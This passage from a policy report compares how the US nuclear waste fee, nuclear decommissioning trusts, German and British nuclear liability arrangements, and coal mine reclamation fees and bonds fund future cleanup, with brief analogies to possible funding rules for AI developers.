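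This is mainly an argument for spending the balance, which Congress could do without renewing the tax. The tax would matter if the prevention work continued for many years, since $5 billion would last only ten years at $500 million a year. Some useful steps would cost far less. Common Dreams reported that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the bureau that inspects offshore rigs from $220 million to $143 million. Restoring the $77 million would take about a fifth of the interest the fund earned in 2024.

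## The nuclear waste fee and the repository that was never built

The oil spill tax pays for accidents that may never happen, but every nuclear reactor produces waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up an arrangement closer to a sale than a tax. Utilities would pay the federal government a fee on the electricity from their reactors. In return, the government would start collecting their spent fuel (used uranium) by January 31, 1998, and bury it. The utilities paid the fee for three decades, but the government has collected almost none of the fuel and expects to pay them about $40 billion more in damages.

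### The bargain

The fee was 1.0 mil, or a tenth of a cent, for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, according to the text of the law in GovInfo's *Nuclear Waste Fund*. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would have paid:

1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 × $0.001 ≈ $7.9 million a year

Owners also owed a one-time fee for fuel they had used before April 1983. Some chose to pay it later, with interest. At the end of 2025, they still owed about $2.8 billion, 45 percent of it in Illinois, according to the state figures in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*.

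Congress set the fee rate in law and required that the fees cover the program's cost. The rate therefore depended on what legislators thought a repository would cost. It was the same for every plant, so a reactor that produced less waste per kilowatt-hour saved nothing. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *DOE Can't Collect Fees for Not Managing Nuclear Waste*, Tubb (2014) proposed charging companies for the service and space they used.

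Each year the energy secretary had to check whether the fee was bringing in too much or too little and, if so, propose a new rate to Congress. The rate stayed at a tenth of a cent for 31 years, while consumer prices more than doubled.

Utilities passed the fee on to their customers. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power in a year paid $10. The amount was small enough for most people to overlook, but the state regulators who approve electricity prices noticed it and helped bring the lawsuit that ended the fee.

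### Yucca Mountain

The 1982 Act told the Department of Energy to compare several sites and to plan for two repositories, so that one region would not have to take all the waste. The department suspended its search for a second site in 1986, after protests in eastern states. Three candidates remained for the first repository, in Texas, Washington State and Nevada. In 1987 Congress amended the law and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas. At the time, Nevada had two of the 435 members of the House, while the Speaker came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State.

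Nevada has no commercial reactors, and its leaders fought the project for decades. When President George W. Bush recommended the site in 2002, the governor vetoed it, as the Act allowed, and Congress overrode the veto. The state also sued and refused the project water. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada became majority leader in 2007 and used the position to cut the project's budget.

The department applied in 2008 for a license to build the repository, ten years after it should have begun collecting fuel. The Obama administration then suspended the project. After a court order, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, finished their safety review. They found in 2015 that the design met nearly all the requirements, except that the department did not control the land and water it needed.

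The first Trump administration asked for money to revive Yucca Mountain in three successive budgets, and Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). No administration has asked since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025) shows that the agency spent $292 on its remaining Yucca Mountain work in May 2025 and had $209,094 left.

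### How the fee ended

In the 1990s the department argued that it had no duty to take the fuel until it had somewhere to put it. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1996 and held that the 1998 deadline was binding. The utilities could not easily stop paying in protest, because the law requires a reactor owner to have a waste contract with the department to get a license.

After the Department of Energy abandoned Yucca Mountain, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, and a group of plant operators went to court. In June 2012 the court found the department's annual review of the fee defective and gave the department six months to respond (Midpage's *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* (2012) summarizes the ruling).

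The department answered that the program would end up somewhere between $2 trillion short and $4.9 trillion ahead. Estimating the balance was difficult partly because the fund would have to earn interest for a century or more. Over 100 years, $30 billion grows to about $217 billion at 2 percent a year and about $3.9 trillion at 5 percent. The department also no longer had a particular repository whose cost it could estimate. The judges were unimpressed and, as Tubb recounts, compared the presentation to the "razzle dazzle" song from the musical *Chicago*.

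In November 2013 the court, in an opinion by Judge Laurence Silberman, agreed with the operators that the department could not charge for disposal while it had no viable alternative to Yucca Mountain. The fee fell to zero on May 16, 2014, and will stay there until the department resumes the Yucca Mountain project or Congress adopts another plan.

Unlike the companies that paid the Superfund and oil spill taxes, the nuclear utilities had contracts, and a legal standard tied their fee to the cost of a service. A court could therefore stop the fee when the service disappeared, although that took 16 years from the missed deadline.

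The ruling also means that utilities now pay nothing toward disposing of the waste their reactors produce. The fee was bringing in about $750 million a year when it ended, so the industry has avoided paying more than $9 billion since. Utilities have never paid the fee for two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

### What the fund holds

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives these totals from 1983 through September 2025:

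| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments from commercial plants | 21.8 |
| Federal payments for defense waste | 3.8 |
| Interest and other investment income | 37.3 |
| **Total income** | **62.9** |
| Yucca Mountain and other work on the first repository | 7.5 |
| Work on a second repository | 0.1 |
| Other waste programs | 3.9 |
| **Total spending** | **11.5** |
| **Balance** | **51.4** |

The accounting firm KPMG audited the fund's 2025 statements and found them accurate in all material respects, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement* (2025). However, KPMG found weak controls over who could use the fund's financial systems.

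In the 2025 fiscal year the fund earned $1.9 billion, more than twice what the fee used to raise annually, while the program spent $22 million. Budget rules make the balance hard for Congress to spend. Congress now releases about $12 million a year from the fund, some of which pays for security and maintenance at Yucca Mountain, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

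It is unclear whether $51.4 billion would be enough to bury the waste. In 2008 the department estimated that Yucca Mountain would cost $96 billion over its lifetime, in 2007 dollars, though that included defense waste. The fund would have decades to earn more interest, but commercial reactors, which have produced about 97,000 metric tons of spent fuel so far, could add another 83,000 by 2070.

### Why taxpayers owe the damages

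Most of this fuel sits at the plants that used it, in pools of water or in steel and concrete casks. The plants' owners have to store and guard it, and they have sued the government for the cost. About a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor. In April 2026, Connecticut Yankee, whose only reactor closed in 1996, was asking a judge for a sixth round of damages (Lotshaw, 2026, *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays*).

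The department first tried to compensate owners from the waste fund, agreeing in 2000 to let one utility deduct storage costs from its fees. Other utilities objected that their customers' disposal money would be paying for the government's breach of contract, and in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not allow the arrangement. General taxpayers therefore pay the damages through the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court judgments against the government.

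By September 2025 the Judgment Fund had paid $12.2 billion, and the government expected to owe another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The total is at least $50.8 billion, which is more than twice what commercial plants have paid into the waste fund and close to that fund's balance. Taxpayers who are also customers of nuclear utilities have in effect paid the government to remove the fuel and are now paying again because it did not.

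The estimate has risen a great deal as the delay has grown. Cawley (2009), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that the government had paid $565 million and that the department expected a total of more than $12 billion if it began taking fuel by 2020. Payments alone have now reached that total. The current estimate could also prove too low, because it assumes that Congress will change the law to allow a central storage site and will pay for one. The site the department envisions would open by 2046, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*.

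### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400,000 megawatts by 2050. If reactors with that capacity ran 90 percent of the time, their operators would owe about $3.2 billion a year under the old fee, which is now set at zero.

Since the 2000s, the government has promised less to new plants, using an amended contract. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University found that this contract may not require the government to take a plant's fuel for several generations, and may reduce or remove its liability if it still hasn't taken the fuel by then. That protects taxpayers from another round of damages, but the government still has nowhere to put the fuel.

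On January 28, 2026, the Department of Energy invited states to host what it calls Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. A campus could make and reprocess fuel, store or bury the remaining waste, and host reactors and data centers. The department received 28 applications from 26 states and in July chose Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for further talks, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). The department predicted that a campus could attract up to $50 billion of investment. The five states agreed to accept waste from around the country in exchange for federal help with nuclear development, according to KUER's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026).

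In early December the department began drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). Of the three, only Tennessee appears on the department's list of states whose plants paid the waste fee.

These talks are at an early stage, and a state could still back out when it has to name a particular valley or county. Yucca Mountain remains the only site the law authorizes as a candidate for permanent disposal. Bills in the current Congress would require state and local consent for a repository.

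### Sweden and Finland

Sweden and Finland also charge nuclear companies for future waste disposal, and both are much further along in building a repository. Posiva, a joint venture of Finland's nuclear companies, has dug tunnels for one at Eurajoki. Sweden's government approved a repository at Forsmark in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

| | United States | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
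| Who sets the charge | Congress, at one rate for all plants | The government, separately for each reactor owner, on the National Debt Office's advice | The economy ministry, from each company's remaining waste costs |
| Who holds the money | The US Treasury | A separate state fund | A separate state fund |
| Who must build | The Department of Energy | SKB, a company that the nuclear industry owns | Posiva, which two power companies own |
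| Can the host refuse? | Nevada did, and Congress overrode it | The municipality normally can | The municipality can |

The Finnish charge, unlike the American one, is based on the ministry's regular estimates of what it would cost each company to deal with its existing waste. The company must keep enough in the fund to cover that amount, so it pays more when the estimate rises and gets money back when it completes some of the work. A company that finds a cheaper safe method therefore saves money. Swedish owners must also provide guarantees in case their reactors close early or disposal costs more than expected.

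In both countries the companies remain responsible for disposing of their own spent fuel, and the state mainly checks the plans and protects the money. American utilities handed that responsibility to the federal government when they signed their contracts.

### The fee or the politics

The American program has spent only 18 percent of the fund's income, so a shortage of money did not stop the repository. A higher fee would have made the fund larger, and a fee that varied with the amount of waste would have made it fairer, but neither would have made Nevada more willing to accept the repository.

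Sweden's history suggests that finding a willing host matters more than the fee. Sweden was already charging reactor owners in the 1980s, when local protests blocked SKB's test drilling. SKB then looked for volunteers, but two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, turned it down in referendums in the 1990s. It succeeded at Forsmark, in a municipality that already had reactors and whose council supported the project. The levy was in place throughout. In the United States, too, states came forward in 2026 without any change in the fee, after the government asked for volunteers and offered them something in return.

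In *America Can't Duck and Cover From Washington's Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*, another Heritage Foundation commentary, Spencer (2026) blames the decision to make the government responsible for waste disposal. On this account, companies had no reason to find their own solutions, and nobody is under much pressure to end the delay because the Judgment Fund compensates companies for waiting. Much of this is persuasive, since the damages do not come out of the Department of Energy's budget, and members of Congress who block a site do not have to find the money in the energy budget. In Finland, by contrast, a delay leaves the companies holding the fuel and still owing the full cost of disposing of it.

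But making industry build the repository would not have removed the need for a willing host. Eight American utilities tried to build their own storage site on a Goshute reservation in Utah. They got a federal license in 2006, but Utah's leaders fought the project, the Interior Department blocked it later that year, and the utilities eventually gave up. The Finnish and Swedish companies had both a duty to build and communities that agreed to host, so their success cannot show which mattered more. Both companies also chose places that already depended on nuclear plants for jobs, which was not true of Nevada.

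The 1987 siting decision seems to be the main reason the repository was never built, and the financial arrangements then made the delay easier to tolerate. A 2011 paper, *NWF Budget and Financial Management*, suggested collecting the fee in cash only as the government spent it. Customers would have kept most of that money while they waited, but the spent fuel would still have been at the plants.

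## Nuclear decommissioning trusts and liability buyouts

The federal waste fee covered only spent fuel. Reactor owners also have to decommission the plant, which means dismantling it and removing the radioactive material left in it. American owners save for this in private trusts. The trusts for the country's 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper, *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (Kock, 2026).

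Each trust serves a single reactor, so it is closer to compulsory saving than to a shared pool like Superfund. If the trust runs short, the owner still owes the difference.

### Keeping the money away from the owner

Since 1988 the NRC has required owners to show that they will be able to pay for decommissioning. They can deposit the full amount before a plant opens, but most pay in gradually. Under the NRC's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, the money must be held in an account separate from the owner's assets and outside the owner's control. An owner can also use a parent company's guarantee or a surety bond, which coal operators use for mine cleanup.

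The rule is stricter for companies that sell power on the open market, which cannot count on a state regulator to raise customers' rates if a trust falls short. These companies cannot manage the trust's investments from day to day, and the trustee generally cannot buy the securities of companies that own reactors. Otherwise, a slump in the nuclear industry could shrink the trust just as the owner got into trouble. Before decommissioning starts, the NRC must get 30 working days' notice of most payments, and it can block them.

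Owners report on their trusts every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing. An owner whose report shows a shortfall has until the next report to fix it, through new contributions, a parent guarantee or investment growth.

### The minimum formula

The NRC sets a minimum for each reactor by adjusting a 1986 cost for later increases in the cost of labor, energy and waste burial:

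minimum = base cost × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

L, E and B are current labor, energy and burial costs as multiples of their January 1986 levels. The base cost depends on the type of reactor and on P, the heat it produces in megawatts:

| Reactor type | Base cost, 1,200 to 3,400 megawatts | Base cost, 3,400 megawatts or more |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water | $(75 + 0.0088P) million | $105 million |
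| Boiling-water | $(104 + 0.009P) million | $135 million |

Short and Toyooka, in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, worked out the 2024 minimum for a large pressurized-water reactor in Texas. Labor cost 3.2 times as much as in 1986, energy about 3.4 times and burial 6.65 times. Multiplied by their weights, these come to 2.08, 0.44 and 1.46, which add up to 3.98:

$105 million × 3.98 ≈ $418 million

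The two reactors at Comanche Peak, near Fort Worth, fit this description. Their official minimum was $416 million each, and the trust for Unit 1 already held $1.1 billion, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*. At Vogtle in Georgia, the minimum was $549 million per reactor, even though the formula uses the same labor costs for both plants. The minimum is higher at Vogtle because burial costs for Georgia's plants are about 12.4 times the 1986 level, while Texas has its own regional disposal site.

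The minimum can also fall. After two of the country's four disposal sites lowered their charges, the NRC's *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (2025) predicted that owners' minimums would be lower on average than in 2023.

The formula leaves out the cost of removing and disposing of spent fuel and demolishing nonradioactive buildings. It also assumes that owners pay to dispose of low-level waste from running the plant out of operating funds, though some may have to store that waste until their plants close. The base costs come from studies finished in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the NRC did not use two studies from the 1990s to update them.

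An owner can submit an estimate for its own site instead, provided it is no lower than the minimum. The estimate for Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania was $921 million, while its sister reactor used the formula and had a minimum of $550 million. The NRC accepts such gaps because it wants the minimum to secure most of the money, not to predict the final cost. In July 2026 it proposed letting owners of some new reactors use an estimate for their specific design, because a formula based on large reactors might set the minimum too high for small ones (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

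The NRC also claimed in *Decommissioning Planning* (Federal Register, 2011) that its funding requirements "create great incentive to minimize contamination." The formula alone cannot create that incentive, because it ignores how contaminated a plant is. An owner that keeps its plant clean saves money only when the plant is decommissioned, and electricity customers may get some of that saving if they paid into the trust.

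### How well funded the trusts are

Kock reported no shortfalls at the 94 operating reactors. The trusts for 23 reactors being decommissioned held about $11.5 billion, and those reactors' owners also satisfied the NRC.

But some trusts pass only because the NRC counts future investment earnings. The agency projected that Beaver Valley 1 would have $415 million when it closes in 2036, less than half of the $921 million estimate. Owners have up to 60 years after closure to finish the work, and they can normally assume the money will grow 2 percent a year above inflation. At that rate, $415 million would take about 40 years to reach $921 million if the owner spent nothing in the meantime, so passing the test can depend on leaving a closed plant standing for decades.

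Early closure ends the sales that fund contributions and gives investments less time to grow before decommissioning can begin. New plants are the most exposed to a shortfall. Vogtle 4 opened in 2024 and had $24 million in its trust at the end of that year, about 4 percent of its minimum. The NRC's projection of $1.05 billion at closure depends on another 38 years of payments and growth. If a reactor closes early without enough money, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to make up the difference.

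Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania closed in 2019, about 15 years before its license was due to expire. Its trust held $633 million at the end of 2024, against remaining costs of $892 million, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning*. The owner had planned to finish decommissioning in 2081, which left ample time for the trust to grow, but now plans to restart the reactor.

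Poor investment returns can hurt many trusts at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would deal with apparent shortfalls. More recently, rising markets have probably helped. The operating reactors' trusts held only about $67 billion at the end of 2022, according to Nuehring's *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025).

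When a closed plant's trust is short of money, the plant's owner or customers can cover the gap. DTE Energy guaranteed $35 million for Fermi 1 in Michigan, whose trust was about $24 million short. At Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania, customers will make up any shortfall through a charge on their electricity bills.

### Selling the plant with its trust

Some owners transfer their license to a specialist, which takes over the plant, the trust and the duty to dismantle the reactor. The specialist profits if the work costs less than it is allowed to draw from the trust.

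In 2010, Exelon made an early deal of this kind with the waste company EnergySolutions at Zion, Illinois. The companies had postponed the transfer in 2008 because falling markets had shrunk the trust. EnergySolutions took the risk of cost overruns and provided a $200 million letter of credit. Electricity customers were entitled to any money left at the end. The NRC released most of the site for other uses in 2023.

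Entergy sold Vermont Yankee to NorthStar, a demolition company, in 2019. NorthStar expects to finish the radiological work by 2030, decades earlier than Entergy had planned. At the end of 2024, the decommissioning trust held $114 million, and an estimated $72 million of radiological work remained.

Holtec, which makes storage casks for spent fuel, bought four plants between 2019 and 2022. It can generally keep surplus trust money, though states have negotiated limits. New York, for example, made Holtec agree to maintain at least $400 million in the Indian Point trusts for the first ten years.

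| Holtec site | Trust balance, end of 2024 | Remaining radiological cost | Misspent, according to NRC inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point, New York (three reactors) | $1,661 million | $1,258 million | $63,000 |
| Palisades, Michigan | $569 million | $412 million | $57,000 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | $485 million | $212 million | $84,000 |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | $362 million | $162 million | $62,000 |

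The NRC has also let Holtec use the trusts to manage spent fuel, so the gap between a trust's balance and the cost of decommissioning is not all profit. Holtec later decided to restart Palisades, and its decommissioning arm, HDI, says the plant returned to operating status in August 2025.

If a decommissioning trust runs out, the plant's buyer has to pay the remaining costs. But the buyer is often a subsidiary with few other assets, so suing it would recover little. The previous owner could have used profits from its other plants. A state that allows the sale therefore has good reason to demand a letter of credit or a minimum balance.

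The misspent money came to $266,000, less than 0.01 percent of what the four sites' trusts held. Nuehring, whom the NRC's inspector general hired partly because of these violations, was more concerned about the agency's checks. The NRC's financial staff made sure each trust held enough but did not review in detail how owners spent the money, and they rarely used the spot-checks their procedures allow.

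Nuehring also compared spending with estimates in 62 annual reports from plants in decommissioning. Spending exceeded the estimate in 49 of them, and in 11 of those the owner gave no explanation. Some of the differences were harmless, such as work done earlier than planned. Nuehring concluded that the NRC's review was sufficient to monitor compliance. A rule the NRC proposed in September 2026 would clarify how owners can use the trusts (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

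### Germany's buyout

German utilities used to record the future cost of dismantling reactors and disposing of waste as a liability on their own books. They invested the money set aside for it in their businesses, so it was only as safe as the companies themselves. By 2015 this looked risky because power prices were low, the government had ordered the last reactors to close by 2022, and E.ON had considered moving its reactors into a separate company.

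A review for the economy ministry that year found that the utilities had set aside about €38 billion. They might need from about €30 billion to €77 billion, depending largely on interest rates.

A government commission then proposed that the utilities would still dismantle their reactors and package the waste, but the state would store and dispose of it in exchange for cash. In July 2017 the utilities paid about €24 billion into KENFO, a public foundation that invests the money. Roughly €17.8 billion was the base amount, which reflected the expected cost of storage and disposal. The other €6.3 billion was a risk surcharge of 35.47 percent.

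A company that paid only the base amount would have remained liable if the fund later ran short. All the companies paid the surcharge, which ended that liability. The commission justified the surcharge as compensation for the risk that disposal would cost more than expected or that the fund's investments would earn less. If the average bill is due after 30 years, an extra 35 percent at the start makes up for returns about one percentage point a year lower than planned. If costs doubled, the surcharge would cover only about a third of the increase.

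Environmental groups objected that the utilities had escaped an open-ended liability for a fixed price. Taxpayers will have to cover any shortfall in the fund, KENFO, and later events have given the objection some support. KENFO lost about 12 percent of its value in 2022. Germany has yet to choose a site for its most radioactive waste, and a 2024 study for the federal waste regulator suggested that the search could last until 2074, past the original target of 2031.

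Defenders of the deal can reply that taxpayers already carried much of this risk, since the state would have had to deal with the waste if a utility went bankrupt. The buyout replaced a doubtful claim on the companies with cash. This is a strong reason for collecting the money up front, but a weaker one for releasing the companies from further payments, because the government could have collected the base amount and kept the right to ask for more. RWE, one of the utilities, made very large profits in 2022 and 2023, and the state could not claim any of them for waste disposal.

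The release probably did little to make the utilities less careful, because they had already produced most of their waste by 2017.

### Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund

The British government explicitly promised to cover any shortfall in the country's nuclear decommissioning fund, and it gets any surplus. It set up the fund in 1996, when it privatized British Energy, the country's main nuclear operator. Electricity prices later fell, and in 2002 the government had to rescue the company. The restructuring that followed made the fund, renamed the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, responsible for decommissioning costs and added the government's guarantee. EDF, the French company that bought British Energy in 2009, pays the fund modest contributions.

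The promise cost taxpayers about £5.1 billion in 2020 and another £5.6 billion soon afterward. By 2021 the estimated cost of decommissioning had nearly doubled in real terms since the restructuring, to £23.5 billion, according to the National Audit Office, which audits the British government. Most of the stations use a gas-cooled design found only in Britain, so there was little experience to base an estimate on.

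The government made the problem worse by keeping most of the fund in a government account, which reduced public borrowing but earned little interest.

### When saving in advance can work

Dismantling an American reactor suits this kind of saving. Owners know roughly when a plant will close. Companies have dismantled several similar plants, so the cost estimates rest on experience. The work also has an end, because the NRC terminates the license once the remaining radioactivity is low enough.

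The 60-year limit allows 50 years for radioactivity to decay and ten for the decommissioning work. In September 2026 the NRC proposed making exceptions to it easier to get, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection* (2026). Longer schedules would give underfunded trusts more time to grow, but would also increase the risk that owners go bankrupt before finishing the work.

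The rules for protecting the money would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A law could require AI developers to put money into trusts they do not control, and bar the trusts from investing in AI companies. Deciding how much the trusts should hold would be much harder, because nobody knows when a released model stops being a hazard or what the harm might cost.

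## Coal mine fees and reclamation bonds

A reactor's owner saves up to dismantle that one reactor, but such savings could not pay to repair the land that coal companies had already damaged, because many of those companies no longer existed. For a century, coal companies had left behind open shafts, unstable cliffs and acidic streams. No federal law required them to reclaim (repair) the land after mining until 1977 (Larson, *Reclamation of Coal Mining Operations*, 2020).

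The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 treats old and new damage separately. Today's mines pay a hazard levy on each ton of coal, which goes toward reclaiming land that companies abandoned before the law. Each new mine must also post a bond, a guarantee that the government can use to reclaim the mine if its operator does not. This makes the bond more like a tenant's security deposit than a levy.

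### A fee on today's coal for yesterday's mines

The original rates appear in *Abandoned mine land reclamation*, a federal notice from the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), which administers the 1977 law. The later rates come from OSMRE's *Notice of Reauthorization of Fee Collection Authority* (2021) and eCFR's *Fee rates*.

| Cents per ton | Original rate | October 2012 to September 2021 | October 2021 to September 2034 |
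|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-mined coal | 35 | 28 | 22.4 |
| Underground coal | 15 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Lignite, a soft brown coal | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |

The fee cannot exceed 10 percent of the coal's value, or 2 percent for lignite. The rate for surface mines is more than twice the rate for underground mines, presumably because surface mining disturbs more land, but it does not depend on how carefully the operator mines.

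Congress first authorized the fee for 15 years and has since renewed it eight times, according to OSMRE's *Reclaiming Abandoned Mine Lands*. The fee now ends on September 30, 2034. Consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1977, so 22.4 cents today is worth about an eighth of the original 35 cents.

By September 2025 the fee had raised $10.5 billion, and the fund had earned another $3.8 billion in interest, according to OSMRE's *Status of the Abandoned Mine Land Reclamation Fund*. States and tribes had received about $6.6 billion of this for reclamation. Much of the rest went to retired miners' health plans or remained unspent. Reclaiming the sites that still lack funding would cost more than coal companies have paid in fees since 1977. OSMRE's *FY 2026 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act AML Grant Distribution* puts the cost at $13.8 billion.

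Although the program covers only old mines, the inventory grew from $10.2 billion in 2017 to $11.6 billion in 2022 (Shelton, 2022) as states added sites and updated their estimates. The total is probably still too low. The federal database counts construction costs but not design or administration, and *Repairing the Damage* (Dixon, 2021) found that many of its estimates were old and not adjusted for inflation.

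Meanwhile, the fee raises less each year as coal production falls. American mines produced 512 million tons in 2024, according to GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety*. Even if all of it had come from surface mines, the fee would have raised only:

512 million tons × $0.224 ≈ $115 million

In 2016 the same calculation gives $204 million, from 730 million tons at 28 cents. Production fell by 30 percent and Congress cut the rate by 20 percent, so the maximum revenue fell by 44 percent, but the cost of repairing the old shafts and cliffs did not fall.

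General taxpayers now supply most of the money. The 2021 infrastructure law, which cut the fee, also provided $11.3 billion over 15 years for abandoned coal mines, according to NRDC's *A Fund for Cleaning Up Coal Mining's Toxic Legacy Dries Up*. In 2026 Congress moved $500 million of that to wildfire management and the Forest Service, a transfer that the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026) protested. States and tribes should still get about $679 million a year, roughly six times the most the fee could raise. Eleven more years of grants and nine more years of fees would provide at most about $8.5 billion, well short of the $13.8 billion.

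The funding also does not closely match each state's needs, because Congress divides the 2021 grant according to how much coal each state mined in the past. The sites on Kansas's list would cost $796 million to clean up, and the state receives $4.5 million a year, so it would need 175 years to pay for them. Illinois has $157 million of cleanup on its list and receives $71 million a year, enough to finish in just over two years.

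### Bonds for new mines

A mine's bond should cover what the government would spend to finish the operator's reclamation plan. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reported about $10.2 billion in bonds in 2017. Surety bonds, for which the operator pays a surety company, made up 76 percent. If the operator doesn't reclaim the mine, the surety company must pay the government or do the work itself. Another 12 percent was collateral, such as cash or a claim on real estate.

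The remaining 12 percent consisted of self-bonds, in which the operator simply promises to pay. To qualify, an operator needs a record of solvency and must pass one of three tests, such as a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds cannot exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

Six states also had alternative systems, mostly bond pools. An operator in a pool can usually post a bond for less than the full cost of reclamation, often a set amount per acre, and pay the pool a fee on each ton it mines. If an operator abandons a mine, the state uses the operator's bond first and then the pool's money.

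Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. Among those outside bond pools, the bond covered the required reclamation work in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in 22 percent. Regulators did not yet know whether the rest would be enough. Bonds fell short when, for example, operators departed from their mining plans or caused water pollution that the bond estimate had not included.

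Regulators can ask for a larger bond when costs rise, but this may come too late. Utah found in 2014 that one mine's $445,000 bond was about $195,000 too small. The operator had already stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and it never provided the extra money. Savage (2022) told Congress that coal companies typically lack spare cash for larger bonds and that surety companies are reluctant to issue them. Regulators therefore have the most power to demand money while a mine is still profitable, although a shortfall seems least urgent then.

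### When coal companies fail together

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American coal companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. All three had used self-bonds, which are backed only by the company itself, so the bonds lost their value just when regulators might have needed them. Demanding replacement bonds was also risky because it could put a company out of business and leave the state with its mines. Wyoming Public Media (2018) reported that taxpayers nearly had to pay for the cleanup, but the companies reorganized and kept mining. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress end self-bonding for coal, and found that Congress had not acted by February 2026.

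Blackjewel's bankruptcy in July 2019 went worse. The company, which operated mines in Wyoming and Appalachia, ran out of money so suddenly that its miners' paychecks bounced. Buyers took some of the mines, but in 2021 a court approved a plan that let Blackjewel abandon Appalachian permits nobody wanted, leaving states and surety companies to reclaim the land.

Until then, regulators could often hope that another company would buy a bankrupt operator's mines and take over the cleanup. Such buyers are harder to find as the industry shrinks, and Appalachian Voices' *Repairing the Damage* (2021) predicted that forfeitures would increase as a result.

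Surety bonds are safer than self-bonds because a company other than the mine operator has to pay. But surety companies guaranteed almost $8 billion of coal reclamation in 2017, and IEEFA, an energy finance research group, questioned whether they could all pay in a sharper downturn. A surety company that specializes in coal might fail along with its customers, while one that also insures highways and office buildings could probably pay many coal claims at once.

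Bond pools have the most trouble when several mines fail at the same time. Suppose a pool covers 50 mines, each producing 1 million tons a year. Each mine would cost $20 million to reclaim and has posted a $2 million bond, so every failure costs the pool $18 million.

| Mines that fail in one year | Pool must find | Mines left to pay | Fee needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 million | 49 | $0.37 a ton |
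| 10 | $180 million | 40 | $4.50 a ton |

Ten times as many failures require a fee twelve times as high, and charging it during a slump could bankrupt more members. The pool could save up beforehand, but at 37 cents a ton it would need about ten years without a failure to collect $180 million. A pool of AI developers would have the same problem if one accident, or a collapse in AI investment, hurt them all at once.

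The small bond also weakens each operator's incentive to reclaim its land. In the example, an operator would have to spend $20 million to get $2 million back. Forfeiting a bond can bar a company from new mining permits, but that matters little to a company that is leaving the business. Federal rules require pools to give operators a "substantial economic incentive" to reclaim their land, but GAO noted that the rules do not define the phrase.

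Bonds in West Virginia have historically covered 10 percent of the actual cost of reclamation, leaving the state's special reclamation fund to pay the other 90 percent, according to West Virginia University (2024). The fund depends on taxes on coal mining, so its income declines with the industry. In 2020 ERP Environmental Fund, a company with about 100 mine permits, ran out of money. Instead of revoking the permits, state regulators asked a court to appoint someone to run the mines, because taking on all the sites at once could have bankrupted the reclamation fund.

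A pool can also depend heavily on one member. In *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, Virginia Conservation Network attributes $190 million of the Virginia pool's liability to self-bonds from one company, A&G Coal, and calls for the company to either prove it can pay or buy full-cost bonds. In 2017, all the self-bonds in Virginia had a total face value of only $25 million.

OSMRE partly approved changes to Ohio's system in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *OSMRE Renews Abandoned Mine Problem Area Description Collections*. Ohio had proposed to revise its bond pool and let operators post full-cost bonds instead. That option could make individual bonds more reliable, but if the strongest companies leave the pool, only weaker ones will be left to support it.

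### How much of the cleanup the bonds would cover

Two estimates compare the money available with the cost of reclaiming modern mines:

| Area | Money available | Estimated cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
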